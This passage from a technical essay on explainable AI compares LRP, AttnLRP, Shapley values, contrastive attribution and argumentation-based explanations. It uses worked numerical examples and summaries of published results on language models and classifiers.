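At sensitivity 0, CAFE's errors matched LRP's in every test, so its gains came from counting the cancelled effects. LRP and gradient times input had identical errors on the synthetic ReLU networks but different errors on the GELU networks, as expected from their equivalence on ReLU networks.

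### Adapting the rules to transformers

Current language models are transformers, and two of their components don't fit the rules above. Attention updates each token's vector with a weighted sum of vectors from other tokens. Both the weights and the vectors depend on the input, so LRP needs a rule for products. Normalisation layers rescale each token's vector by a statistic of that vector, such as its standard deviation.

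*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) describes two solutions. Ali and colleagues (2022) treat the attention weights and the standard deviation as constants, which makes both components linear. AttnLRP (Achtibat and colleagues, 2024) also treats the standard deviation as a constant, but it divides the relevance of a product equally between its two factors, so it can trace relevance into the calculation of the attention weights.

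The loan score f(a, b) = 6a − a² − ab contains a product of this kind. For the applicant, with a = 4 and b = 1, the first two terms add up to 8 and belong to the accounts, so the attributions depend on who gets the −4 from the product:

| Treatment of the term −ab | Open accounts | Missed payment |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments constant | +4 | 0 |
| Equal split | +6 | −2 |
| Accounts constant | +8 | −4 |

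The equal split agrees with integrated gradients and Shapley values. The other two rows match the two orders in which the Shapley calculation adds the features. Holding the attention weights constant has a similar effect to the first row. A token gets credit for the content it supplies but none for changing how much attention other tokens receive.

AttnLRP uses gradient times input to pass relevance back through the softmax, which turns attention scores into weights. This rule breaks conservation, but Arras and colleagues consider the loss justifiable because a softmax has non-zero outputs even when all its inputs are zero, so it behaves as though it had a bias.

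They also prove that software can compute both versions as gradient times input on a modified network, which produces the same outputs but treats selected quantities as constants when computing slopes. Treating half of a product as constant gives each factor half its usual slope, which is the equal split. Their code ran 1.5 to 2 times as fast as the existing AttnLRP software.

*Revisiting LRP* (Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues, 2025) argues that these methods overlook word order. A transformer encodes each token's position, for example by adding a position vector to the token's embedding. These methods leave that vector's relevance out of the total. The paper's method, PA-LRP, treats each input as a token together with its position, and collects the position's relevance separately in every layer.

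They tested it on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model that classifies film reviews, by adding tokens in order of relevance and tracking the model's output. On a measure where higher is better, AttnLRP scored 0.779, positions alone scored 0.771 and the combined method scored 0.796. For next-word prediction with Llama 3 8B, the score rose only from 0.559 to 0.562.

PA-LRP's final step adds up only the positive relevance. When Bakish and colleagues removed the mechanism that includes this step, the film-review score fell to 0.759, below AttnLRP's. The method may rank tokens better than earlier methods, but its scores can't show that a token lowered the output.

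### A comparison on language models

Arras and colleagues compared these methods on subject-verb agreement, a task with a plausible right answer. In "the keys to the cabinet are", the verb is plural because its subject, "keys", is plural. For each of about 29,000 natural sentences, they explained the logit of the verb form the model predicted minus that of the opposite form. A good method should give the subject a high positive attribution. The comparison also included ALTI-Logit, which breaks the logit into contributions from attention and the other blocks but doesn't trace the other blocks' contributions back to earlier tokens.

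The table shows how often one of the two highest-scoring tokens belonged to the subject, and then the accuracy of the signs for one model.

| Method | BERT-base | GPT2-XL | Llama-3.2-3B | Signs, Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | – | 0.885 | 0.614 | 0.297 |
| LRP | 0.688 | 0.823 | 0.747 | 0.231 |
| AttnLRP | 0.775 | 0.779 | 0.885 | 0.326 |
| Gradient (norm) | 0.775 | 0.579 | 0.275 | 0.127 |
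| Gradient times input | 0.292 | 0.321 | 0.377 | 0.514 |
| Random scores | 0.080 | 0.277 | 0.241 | 0.501 |

AttnLRP did best on the Llama models and ALTI-Logit on the GPT-2 models. Arras and colleagues couldn't explain the difference, because the models have mostly similar components. Gradient times input performed close to random on GPT-2, and its heatmaps looked very noisy.

The sign measure counts a token as correct if it is in the subject and has a positive attribution, or is outside the subject and has a zero or negative one. Every decomposition method did worse than random scores on every model. The norm of the gradient is never negative, so it labels every token as part of the subject and is right only for the small share that are. Arras and colleagues blame the measure, because a word outside the subject need not favour the wrong verb form. That seems right, since a determiner such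 as "these" can also point to a plural verb. If so, the comparison helps show which method finds the subject but gives little evidence about whether the negative attributions are correct.

### One function, two sets of attributions

Sundararajan and colleagues object that LRP and DeepLIFT violate their axiom of implementation invariance, because two networks that compute the same function can get different attributions. The loan score gives a simple case. Written as a sum of three terms, with the equal split for products, it gives +6 for the accounts and −2 for the missed payment. The same function can also be written as

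f(a, b) = a · (6 − a − b)

For the applicant this is 4 × 1 = 4, and the equal split gives 2 to each factor. The basic rule then divides the second factor's 2 among its terms, 6, −4 and −1, giving them +12, −8 and −2. The accounts therefore get 2 − 8 = −6, the missed payment gets −2, and the constant keeps +12. Rearranging the formula has changed the accounts' contribution from +6 to −6 without changing any applicant's score. Bach and colleagues allow an analyst to redistribute a bias's share among the inputs. Dividing the constant's 12 equally between the two inputs here would give 0 to the accounts and +4 to the missed payment.

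One reply is that the objection doesn't apply to every LRP rule. On ReLU networks, the basic rule is gradient times input, which depends only on the function the network computes, so it satisfies the requirement. But this defence covers only a rule that lacks most of what distinguishes LRP from gradients.

Someone studying a network's internal calculation may reasonably reject the requirement if they want different attributions for different calculations. But such attributions don't help the loan applicant, who wants to know how the accounts affected the score rather than how a programmer arranged the formula.

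### Insensitivity to later layers

Sixt and colleagues (2020) found that many backward methods, including LRP with positive-only rules, give attributions that barely depend on a network's later layers, because the methods repeatedly average relevance as they pass it back. Suppose each layer has two units, and each unit passes 60% of its relevance to the unit directly below and 40% to the other. If the relevance starts in the left unit, the split between left and right is 0.6 and 0.4 after one layer, 0.52 and 0.48 after two, and 0.504 and 0.496 after three. If it starts in the right unit, the split after three layers is 0.496 and 0.504, which is almost the same, so the choice of which class to explain has little effect on the attributions.

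Rules with negative shares can increase the difference between two starting points. For example, if each unit passed a share of +3 to the unit directly below it and −2 to the other unit in that layer, the difference would grow fivefold per layer. Discarding negative contributions makes heatmaps cleaner, but it removes part of what distinguishes one output from another.

Binder and colleagues offer another explanation. They prove that the alpha-beta rule keeps attributions within limits that don't depend on the size of the network's weights. With β = 0, every attribution is between 0 and the score. With β = 1, the positive attributions in a three-layer network add up to at most 32 times the score. They regard this as a form of robustness, and it makes averages over altered copies of an input more predictable. But the averaging argument explains why the pattern of attributions survives when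 the weights change, and a limit on their size doesn't.

*Playing the Network Backward* (May 2026) describes the backward pass as a game in which two players trace routes from the output to the input. Each negative weight on a route passes the turn to the other player. An input's score is the total weight of the routes that reach it on one player's turn minus the total weight of those that reach it on the other's. The paper proves that, on ReLU networks, gradients and the alpha-beta rules each arise from a different version of this game.

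The paper then replaces the learned weights of an image transformer with random ones. The distribution of routes changes as much as it would between two unrelated random networks, but the heatmaps from the alpha-beta rule keep a rank correlation of 0.454 with the originals, the highest of any method tested. The calculation depends on the weights, but much of the information about them is lost when the routes are added up into one number per pixel. The paper acknowledges that the heatmaps still fail this randomization test.

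Changing the game's rules produces new attribution methods. On 565 images from 50 classes, a tuned version scored 0.711 for how well its attributions fell on the pictured object, compared with 0.644 for the best existing methods and 0.509 for the untuned alpha-beta rule. AttnLRP did better in a second test, which deleted the highest-scoring pixels and measured how far the model's output fell. It scored 6.43, against 7.48 for the tuned version (lower is better). Concentrating the attributions on the object made them less faithful to the model, which may also use the background.

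A practical precaution is to run the same analysis on an untrained network. In *Attribution-Based Diagnostics for Single-Cell Foundation Models*, Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues (2026) use LRP to find which genes support or oppose a model's predictions about cells. On simulated gene networks, they compare the trained model with versions whose weights are wholly or partly random, so that they don't mistake a pattern created by the architecture for something the model learned. Their conclusions still depend strongly on the baseline and the random model they choose for comparison.

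## What a plus or a minus sign means

A plus sign on an attribution means that the feature raised a particular target score relative to a particular baseline, given a particular way of dividing the input into features. A minus sign means that the feature lowered that score. The analyst chooses the target, the baseline and the division, and changing any of them can reverse the sign even if the model and the input stay the same. Changing the attribution method can also reverse it, so the worked examples below all use Shapley values.

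### Changing the baseline

The loan applicant has four open accounts, one missed payment and a score of 4. Against the baseline (0, 0), the accounts get +6 and the missed payment gets −2. We could instead compare the applicant with someone who has three open accounts and no missed payments. That person scores f(3, 0) = 9, the highest score the formula allows.

1. If we change the accounts first, the score goes from 9 to 8 and then to 4. The accounts contribute −1 and the missed payment −4.
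2. If we change the missed payments first, the score goes from 9 to 6 and then to 4. The missed payment contributes −3 and the accounts −2.
3. The averages are −1.5 for the accounts and −3.5 for the missed payment, which add up to 4 − 9 = −5.

The table repeats the calculation for other baselines, all without missed payments.

| Accounts in the baseline | Baseline score | Attribution of open accounts | Attribution of missed payment |
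|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +6 | −2 |
| 1 | 5 | +1.5 | −2.5 |
| 2 | 8 | −1 | −3 |
| 3 | 9 | −1.5 | −3.5 |
| 4 | 8 | 0 | −4 |
| 5 | 5 | +3.5 | −4.5 |

The sign for the accounts changes twice, because the formula gives the highest scores for a moderate number of accounts. Four is better than none or five, but worse than two or three. These attributions are all correct answers to different questions. The first row shows a borrower whether opening any accounts was worthwhile, and the fourth shows what separates them from the best possible score.

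Because of completeness, the attributions sum to a negative number when the baseline scores higher than the input, and to a positive number when it scores lower. A list of mostly negative attributions may therefore just mean that the analyst chose a high-scoring baseline. Naming the baseline in the explanation avoids this confusion, for example "compared with someone who has three accounts and no missed payments, your four accounts lowered the score by 1.5."

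### Changing the target score

Suppose a feature adds 1 to the logit of class A, 3 to the logit of class B and nothing to the logit of class C. Its attribution is +1 for A's logit, 1 − 3 = −2 for A's logit minus B's, and +1 for A's logit minus C's. The feature raises A's logit relative to C's but lowers it relative to B's, so whether it supports A depends on which class A is compared with.

A feature can also get a positive attribution for a single logit when it has no effect on the prediction. The softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so a feature that adds 5 to every logit leaves every probability unchanged. It still gets +5 for whichever class the analyst chooses to explain. If the analyst instead explains the difference between two logits, the 5s cancel and the feature gets zero.

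### Changing the features

A hypothetical sentiment model scores "not" alone at −1, "bad" alone at −3, the phrase "not bad" at +1 and an empty text at 0. If each word is a feature, "not" contributes −1 when we add it first and 1 − (−3) = +4 when we add it second, so its Shapley value is the average, +1.5. "Bad" contributes −3 when we add it first and +2 when we add it second, so its Shapley value is −0.5. If the whole phrase is a single feature, its value is +1.

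"Bad" therefore has a negative attribution, even though the phrase it belongs to has a positive one and deleting "bad" would lower the score from +1 to −1. The attribution is negative because the average includes the case where "bad" appears without "not", which doesn't occur in the original text.

Merging some features can reverse the sign of another feature's attribution. Suppose that three words add 12 to a score if all of them are present, and that the third word also subtracts 5 by itself. Shapley values split the 12 equally among the features, so with three separate words, the third word's attribution is 4 − 5 = −1. If the analyst merges the first two words into a phrase, the 12 is split between two features, and the third word gets 6 − 5 = +1. Integrated gradients avoids this problem because a group's attribution is the sum of its members' attributions, so merging some features doesn't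 affect the others.

### Zeros and interactions

An attribution of zero can mean either that a feature has no effect or that its effects cancelled out. The standard example of cancellation is an exclusive-or, a function that returns 1 if exactly one of two features is present and 0 otherwise. It reverses the outputs of the matching network from the previous section, so when both features are present, each again gets zero. Yet removing either one would change the output from 0 to 1.

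CAFE's remedy is to give each feature separate positive and negative scores. Another is to report an interaction score, which measures how far the joint effect of two features differs from the sum of their separate effects:

interaction = v(both) − v(first only) − v(second only) + v(neither)

With only two features, each one's Shapley value is its effect alone plus half the interaction.

| Features | First alone | Second alone | Interaction | Total | Shapley values |
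|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open accounts, missed payment | +8 | 0 | −4 | +4 | +6 and −2 |
| "not", "bad" | −1 | −3 | +5 | +1 | +1.5 and −0.5 |
| Exclusive-or | +1 | +1 | −2 | 0 | 0 and 0 |

The interaction column shows effects that aren't visible in the Shapley values. The two words are negative separately and positive only together, and the zeros in the last row come from two real effects that cancel.

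The sign of an interaction, however, needs its own interpretation. If either of two sentences is enough to raise a score by 10, and having both raises it no further, their interaction is 10 − 10 − 10 + 0 = −10. The minus sign means that the sentences are redundant, not that either one lowers the score. There are also many interactions to report, since a prompt of 1,000 tokens has 499,500 pairs of tokens and about 166 million triples.

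Pairs are the natural unit of attribution for models that encode two texts separately and compute how similar they are. In *An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders*, Möller, Nikolaev and Padó (2023) attribute the similarity score to pairs of tokens, one from each text. Their method starts from the same four-term difference as the interaction score. They modify the model so that the three terms involving a baseline text are zero, which makes the pair attributions add up to the similarity score. This modification requires retraining, and it lowered their best model's correlation with human ratings by 1.7 points.

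In one example, the model matched "not … good" in one sentence with "bad" in the other. In another, "poorly" reversed the meaning of its sentence and contributed negatively to the similarity score. The share of negative attributions depended on which layer's token vectors served as features. At layer 11, 38% of the pair attributions were negative. At the final output, only about 5% were, and the negative contribution of "poorly" disappeared. Möller and colleagues therefore consider the output attributions less informative, although both sets explain the same score.

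### Contrastive attribution

A contrastive attribution explains why a model produced one output rather than another, using the difference between their logits as the target score. *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) explained a text classifier's prediction by contrasting it with one alternative label. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) extended the idea to language models, whose predictions range over tens of thousands of tokens.

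They call the predicted token the target and the alternative the foil. For a method that satisfies additivity, a token's contrastive attribution is

φᵢ(target logit − foil logit) = φᵢ(target logit) − φᵢ(foil logit)

The main example is the prompt "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2 continues with "barking". Ordinary gradient times input usually gives the highest score to the last word before the prediction, here "from". That word calls for a verb ending in "-ing", which makes "barking" more likely, but also "crying" and "walking". The word "dog" gets a positive attribution when "crying" is the foil, the alternative to which "barking" is compared. When the foil is "walking", "stop" gets a positive attribution, presumably because people are more likely to want to stop barking than walking.

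The formula applies to gradient times input and to erasure, which measures how the logits change when one token's embedding is set to zero. Yin and Neubig also define a contrastive version of the gradient norm, but like the ordinary norm, it has no sign.

One test of the methods used pairs of sentences that differ in one word and in whether they are grammatical. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", for example, "teenagers" is the reason to prefer "themselves" to "herself". Across 12 sets of such pairs, the contrastive versions generally ranked the relevant word higher than the ordinary versions did, for both GPT-2 and GPT-Neo. The improvement tended to be larger when the relevant word was further from the prediction. The ordinary versions sometimes did no better than random scores.

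Yin and Neubig also asked ten graduate students in machine learning to guess which of two words GPT-2 had given a higher probability. The students made 4,000 guesses, about 800 for each type of explanation.

| Explanation shown | Correct guesses | Students found it useful |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | – |
| Gradient times input | 64.0% | 62.1% |
| Contrastive gradient times input | 65.6% | 63.9% |
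| Erasure | 63.1% | 46.5% |
| Contrastive erasure | 64.6% | 64.9% |

Yin and Neubig describe the contrastive gains as statistically significant after allowing for differences between students and word pairs. But the gains are small, at 12 or 13 more correct guesses out of 800. When GPT-2's own choice was wrong, students with a contrastive explanation guessed correctly 52% of the time, barely better than chance. For erasure, the share of explanations that students found useful rose by 18 percentage points while students' accuracy rose by only 1.5, so an explanation can seem much more helpful without making people much better at predicting the model.

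### A useful minus sign

Subject-verb agreement shows what a negative attribution can add. *Attribution Analysis of Grammatical Dependencies in LSTMs* (Hao, 2020) studies an LSTM, a type of network that reads text one word at a time and was common before transformers. In one of the sentence types, "The senator knows many different foreign languages and is", the verb "is" must agree with "senator", but the plural noun "languages" is closer.

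Hao used LRP to explain the logit of the correct verb form minus that of the incorrect one. In most sentences of this type, the phrase after the first verb ("many different foreign languages") had a negative attribution. When the model chose correctly, the positive attributions of the other words, mainly the subject and the first verb, outweighed it. The model made mistakes when the first verb's attribution was close to zero. A heatmap of absolute values would show that the model responded to the distracting phrase, but not that the phrase favoured the wrong answer.

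The word "and" also often had a large attribution, which was positive only when the correct verb was plural. Hao suggests that "and" pushes the model towards plural verbs in general, since subjects joined by "and" are plural. If so, the word has the same influence in every sentence, and the sign of its attribution depends on which verb form the analyst treats as correct.

*diagNNose* (Jumelet, 2020) explains an error made by DistilRoBERTa, a transformer. In "The athletes above Barbara approve", the model ranks "approves" above the correct "approve". It ranked the correct verb form higher in only 32% of sentences with a plural subject followed by a singular name, compared with 82% when both were singular. Jumelet divides the logits of "approve" and "approves" separately into contributions from each word, and concludes that "athletes" contributed too little to overcome the negative contributions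 of other features.

Separate explanations are easy to misread, though. A word that lowers the logit of "approve" by 1 might lower that of "approves" by 2, so it favours "approve", the correct verb, despite its minus sign. To see this, the reader has to subtract one attribution from the other, which a contrastive attribution does automatically.

### Language-model failures on realistic benchmarks

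These examples are short and have an obvious alternative answer. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, tested whether contrastive attribution also works on ordinary benchmark failures. They used small Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and proceeded as follows:

1. Collect wrong answers from four benchmarks.
2. Find the first token at which each answer goes wrong. Several language models propose a token and people check it.
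3. Choose a contrast token that would have led to a better answer, preferably from the model's own ten most likely tokens.
4. Use AttnLRP to attribute the wrong token's logit minus the contrast token's logit.
5. Judge by eye whether the attributions explain the mistake. If they don't, trace them through the network's layers in a diagram called an attribution graph.

| Benchmark | Task | Failures collected | Share suitable for analysis |
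|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | 265 | 20.8% |
| GAIA2 | Acting through software tools | 300 | 17.0% |
| MATH | Mathematics | 91 | 40.7% |
| EvalPlus | Writing code | 270 | 19.6% |

Only about a fifth of the 926 failures were suitable for the method, which needs a mistake that depends on one identifiable token. On IFEval and GAIA2, Tan and colleagues excluded about two thirds of the failures because they couldn't find a contrast token that would have corrected the answer.

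One prompt asked for a travel itinerary in Shakespearean style without any commas. The smallest model began "In the land of thy golden halls" and then wrote a comma. The contrast token was "and", so a positive attribution favoured the comma and a negative one opposed it. The word "commas" in the instruction should have had a clearly negative attribution, and it did in the 4-billion-parameter model but not in the smallest one. Tan and colleagues call this underweighting a relevant token, and it was the most common pattern on all four benchmarks.

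They report that the input attributions gave no clue to the mistake in 23 (40%) of 57 failures, which came from every benchmark except GAIA2. If the proportion is similar for the other suitable failures, input attributions explained about one in eight of all the failures collected. Attribution graphs explained some of the remaining cases but left a substantial fraction of the mathematical failures unexplained.

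One of these cases shows why. After calculating that 1.0175 to the power of 20 is about 1.4, the smallest model ranked "0" above "1" when writing the digits of the result. The mistake seems to come from how the model did the calculation. Attributions to the input can show which digits influenced the answer, but not which step of the arithmetic went wrong.

The proportion explained also depends on who is judging. Before discussing their definitions, two annotators classified between 47% and 71% of cases the same way, depending on the benchmark. Afterwards, they agreed on 88% of a set of 34 cases. The choice of contrast token mattered less. When Tan and colleagues tried three alternative contrast tokens for each of 12 failures, an average of 7.5 of the ten tokens with the highest positive attributions stayed the same.

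They also checked the attributions by masking tokens in 60 failures, starting with those that most favoured the mistake. Masking an average of 1.7 tokens was enough to make the model prefer a different output token, compared with 3.7 when they ranked tokens by gradients. This is evidence that the highest-scoring tokens mattered. But switching to another wrong token also counted as a success, and they didn't compare the results with masking tokens at random.

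When Tan and colleagues ran larger models on the same failures, the attributions became more negative, especially for tokens in the instructions. They take this as evidence that the larger models improved for the right reasons. But part of the shift follows from arithmetic, because the attributions should add up to roughly the logit difference, which is negative once a model prefers the correct token. The attributions for the instructions had no negative total in the smallest model and a clearly negative one in the larger models, which is more informative than the overall shift.

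## Reading signs as support and attack

In a contrastive attribution, some words count towards one continuation and others towards the alternative. Researchers in formal argumentation, a branch of AI that studies how conflicting arguments combine, treat a feature with a positive attribution as an argument for the output and a feature with a negative attribution as an argument against it. In *Argumentative XAI*, a survey of the field, Čyras, Rago and colleagues (2021) count attribution methods as argumentative because these methods link inputs to outputs through weighted positive and negative relations.

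### Arguments, attacks and strengths

Much of the field builds on a 1995 paper by Phan Minh Dung. Dung represents arguments as points in a graph, where an arrow from one to another means that the first attacks the second. If c attacks b and b attacks a, then c defends a, and a reasoner can accept a and c together. Later work added arrows for support, and then gave each argument an initial strength between 0 and 1, which its supporters raise and its attackers lower. A gradual semantics is a set of formulas for computing the final strengths. In one such semantics, DF-QuAD, a lone supporter of strength s raises an argument's strength from τ to τ + (1 − τ)s, and a lone attacker of strength s lowers it from τ to τ(1 − s).

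LIME and SHAP return a list of numbers, so a reader can build only a flat graph from them, with every arrow running from an input to the output. For the loan applicant, the Shapley values of +6 and −2 become a support arrow from the accounts and an attack arrow from the missed payment. But a missed payment doesn't change the score of someone with no accounts. It only reduces what the accounts add. A better graph has the missed payment attacking the accounts, and the accounts supporting a high score. With initial strengths of 0.5 and DF-QuAD, this graph gives:

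| Arguments present | Strength of "high score" | Change from 0.5 | Loan score |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| accounts | 0.75 | +0.25 | 8 |
| missed payment | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| both | 0.625 | +0.125 | 4 |

The changes are proportional to the loan scores, so the graph reproduces the interaction. But a model that just added 6 points for the accounts and subtracted 2 for the missed payment would have the same Shapley values as the loan score, so you can't tell from the two attributions which graph is right.

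### Adding the hidden units

In *Deep Argumentative Explanations*, Albini, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues (2020) criticise flat explanations for this reason and add arguments that represent units inside the network. Their main example is a classifier that sorts news articles into four classes. It reads up to 150 words and passes them through 20 filters, units that respond to short phrases. Each filter becomes an argument for or against the predicted class, and each word an argument for or against the filters it influences. The signs come from LRP or, in a simpler version, from the product of a unit's activation and the weight on its connection.

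Suppose a filter has an activation of 3, made up of +4 from one word and −1 from another, and its relevance to the class is −1.5. LRP divides this relevance between the words in proportion to their contributions, giving −2 to the first and +0.5 to the second. A flat explanation shows only that the second word supports the class, while the deep explanation also shows that it does so by attacking a filter that attacks the class.

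The strengths in this example are the absolute values 2, 0.5 and 1.5. Albini and colleagues want an argument's strength to equal the total strength of its supporters minus that of its attackers, as it does here (2 − 0.5 = 1.5). They present this as a property of sound debate, and for a network without biases it is also LRP's conservation rule.

One explanation contained 73 arguments, so the display shows only the three strongest supporters and attackers. Each filter appears as a cloud of the training phrases that activate it most. The version for photographs leaves out attacks, so it has no minus signs.

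They tested the news version on 72 people recruited online, few of whom knew anything about machine learning:

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Match a filter's word cloud to a class | 97% chose a class that the filter strongly supports |
| Choose which of four phrases fits a word cloud | 65.5% correct (25% by guessing) |
| Predict the class from the strongest supporting and attacking filter | over 80% correct |
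| Match a phrase that activated a filter to a class | 96% chose a class that the phrase strongly supports |
| Choose which of two words fits a word cloud, the filter's strongest supporter or its strongest attacker | 85% chose the supporter |

Participants also said the deep explanations gave them more insight into the network than LIME or SHAP did. They trusted the deep explanations more than SHAP's, but the difference from LIME wasn't significant.

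These results show that people can follow the explanations, but not that the signs are right. The network had classified every test article correctly with over 95% confidence, and in such cases its reasons are most likely to match a person's. The comparison with LIME and SHAP can't show whether the argumentative format helped, because only the deep explanations also had filters and word clouds.

A separate test compared hidden-unit activations for pairs of similar inputs with similar outputs. The activations still differed by 19% to 41% on average, so a flat explanation could miss a real difference in how the network reached its answer. When Albini and colleagues kept only pairs whose activations were also similar, the average difference between the explanations fell by 32% to 56%. Some decrease was almost inevitable, because the method computes its strengths from the network's internal values.

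### Networks that already are argumentation graphs

Deep argumentative explanations select some of a network's units and leave out the rest. Potyka (2020), in *Interpreting Neural Networks as Quantitative Argumentation Frameworks*, proves that for one class of networks nothing needs leaving out. The class consists of layered networks whose units use the logistic function, φ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. He translates them as follows:

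| Neural network | Argumentation graph |
|---|---|
| Unit | Argument |
| Positive weight | Support |
| Negative weight | Attack |
| Input value, or φ(bias) for later units | Initial strength |
| Activation | Final strength |

An argument with initial strength β, and with supporters and attackers of strength sᵢ and weight wᵢ, gets the final strength

φ( ln(β/(1 − β)) + Σᵢ wᵢsᵢ )

If β = φ(bias), the logarithm equals the bias, and the formula is the usual one for a logistic unit. For example, a unit with no bias has an initial strength of 0.5. If it has a supporter of strength 1 and weight 2 and an attacker of strength 0.5 and weight −2, the sum is 1 and the final strength is 0.73. One pass through the network computes every strength exactly.

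Potyka also shows that this semantics satisfies nearly all the properties that argumentation researchers had proposed, and does so better than some semantics designed for the purpose. Garcez, Gabbay and Lamb had earlier translated argumentation graphs into three-layer neural networks, as *From Weighted Conditionals of Multilayer Perceptrons to Gradual Argumentation and Back* (2021) describes. *Many-valued Argumentation, Conditionals and a Probabilistic Semantics for Gradual Argumentation* (2022) extends the reading to networks whose layers use different activation functions.

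Potyka doubts that the translation helps anyone understand a trained network, because the resulting graph is as large and dense as the network. He expects more benefit from working in the other direction, such as learning the strengths in a small argumentation graph from data.

Potyka's labels can also contradict the signs of attributions. He counts a positive weight as support whatever the input's value, but the investor's first investment had a positive weight and still got a negative attribution when compared with someone who had invested more. A reader who goes by the attribution would call the investment an attack on the final capital, when it is actually a support that is smaller than the other person's.

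### Attributions for arguments

Once a graph has more than a few arrows, it needs explaining too. Kampik, Potyka and colleagues (2024), in *Contribution Functions for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Graphs*, borrow the methods of feature attribution to measure how much one argument contributes to another's strength. They compare four functions:

- Removal: how much the final strength changes when the argument is deleted from the graph.
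- Intrinsic removal: the same, after first deleting the arrows that point at the argument, so that it gets no credit for help from others.
- Shapley: the average effect of adding the argument, over all orders.
- Gradient: the slope with respect to the argument's initial strength.

In one of their examples, c supports b and b attacks a. All three start at 0.5. Under DF-QuAD, c raises b to 0.75, and b lowers a to 0.125.

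| Contribution to a | b | c | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | −0.375 | −0.125 | −0.5 |
| Intrinsic removal | −0.25 | −0.125 | −0.375 |
| Shapley | −0.3125 | −0.0625 | −0.375 |
| Gradient | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.5 |

Argument c contributes negatively to a under every function, although c's only arrow is a support. So when we call an argument a "supporter", we have to say what it supports.

Kampik and colleagues then test the functions against a list of principles, under five different semantics and for graphs without cycles:

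| Principle | Requirement | Removal | Intrinsic removal | Shapley | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directionality | An argument with no path to a contributes zero | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Contribution existence | If a's strength changes from its initial value, some other argument has a non-zero contribution | 2 of 5 semantics | 2 of 5 | yes | 2 of 5 |
| Quantitative contribution existence | The contributions add up to that change | no | no | yes | no |
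| Local faithfulness | The sign matches the effect of a small change in initial strength | no | no | no | yes |
| Counterfactuality | The sign matches the effect of removing the argument | yes | no | no | no |

The third principle is completeness. Redundancy causes the second principle's failures. Under DF-QuAD, one attacker at full strength reduces an argument's strength to 0, so if there are two such attackers, removing either changes nothing and both slopes are zero. Even where the second principle holds, contributions can become negligible. Under a different semantics, for example, ten supporters of strength 1 together raise an argument's strength from 0.5 to 0.995. Each has a Shapley contribution of about 0.05 but a removal contribution of only 0.001.

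Kampik and colleagues show that no function can satisfy both of the last two principles. In their example, e supports three arguments with initial strengths of 0. One of these supports a, and the other two attack it. If a starts at 0.5, its final strength is 0.5 − 0.5e(1 − e), where e is the strength of argument e. At e = 0.75 this is about 0.41. Removing e would raise a to 0.5, so counterfactuality requires e's contribution to be negative. But the slope of a's strength with respect to e is +0.25, so local faithfulness requires the contribution to be positive. The same conflict arises with the applicant's accounts, where the slope is −3 and the removal effect is +4.

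*Impact Measures for Gradual Argumentation Semantics* (2024) notes that these functions apply only to graphs without cycles and measure the influence of only one argument at a time. Its own measures don't have these restrictions.

### Explaining why one argument beats another

In *Contrastive Explanations in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks*, Yin, Potyka and colleagues (2026) extend the contribution functions to the difference between two arguments. They prove that a contrastive score that depends only on an argument's separate contributions to these two must be the first contribution minus the second if it meets three conditions. Swapping the two compared arguments must reverse the score's sign, the scores for A versus B and B versus C must add up to the score for A versus C, and an argument that affects only the first of the two must keep its ordinary score. This result supports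 the subtraction that Yin and Neubig use for language models.

Yin and colleagues open with an example that classifies an animal as a zebra, horse or tiger. Stripes support zebra and attack horse, while being a herbivore supports both. With initial strengths of 0.5 and DF-QuAD, zebra ends at 0.875 and horse at 0.5. The explanation of zebra over horse is meant to pick out stripes, and it does. When contributions are measured by removing each argument, stripes contribute +0.125 to zebra and −0.25 to horse, so the contrast (zebra minus horse) is +0.375. The herbivore argument contributes +0.125 to zebra and +0.25 to horse, a contrast of −0.125. It supports zebra but counts against it in the comparison, because zebra already has another supporter and gains less from this one than horse does.

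They also test whether contrasts can expose bias. In COMPAS data on criminal defendants, they raised the recorded risk category of about 70% of the African-American defendants rated low or medium, then trained a small network on the altered data. For one defendant classified as medium risk, race had a gradient contribution of −0.0175 to "medium", the smallest of eight features. Its contribution to "medium" rather than "low" was +0.2764, the largest. Across 141 defendants, the average rank of race rose from 5.16 without the contrast to 2.62 with it.

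All 141 were people whose classification changed from medium to low when the researchers changed only their race. Race was therefore certain to matter to that contrast, and the test doesn't show how often the method would raise a false alarm. The result also didn't depend on argumentation. The graph is Potyka's translation of the network, so its gradients are the network's ordinary gradients, and an analyst could have subtracted those directly.

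### Support and attack from correlations

In *A Causal Argumentation Method for Explainability of Machine Learning Models*, Salgado, Kendall and Ceberio (2026) derive the arrows from data instead of from a network. They use a causal discovery algorithm to propose which variables influence which, based on tests of which ones remain correlated when others are held fixed. They treat an arrow as a support if the correlation along it is positive and as an attack if it is negative. The method then searches for sets of arguments that don't attack one another and that counterattack every outside argument that attacks them.

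On records of 891 Titanic passengers, one such set contains "died", male, third class and a low fare, and another contains "survived", female, first class and a higher fare. Salgado and colleagues report that sex, class and age, the features that SHAP ranks highest, also appear most consistently in their sets.

But both sets also contain an age under 6.5 and boarding at Cherbourg. Membership therefore means only that a feature doesn't conflict with the others in the set, not that it favours the outcome. The graph also comes from data on who survived, not from a model's predictions, so it would be the same for a model that ignored sex. Salgado and colleagues call the explanations plausible hypotheses and say that the causal directions remain unconfirmed.

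### Information or vocabulary?

In a flat list of attributions, "support" and "attack" are only other names for positive and negative signs. The labels may even mislead, because each arrow in a standard argumentation graph is fixed as support or attack, while a feature's effect can depend on other features.

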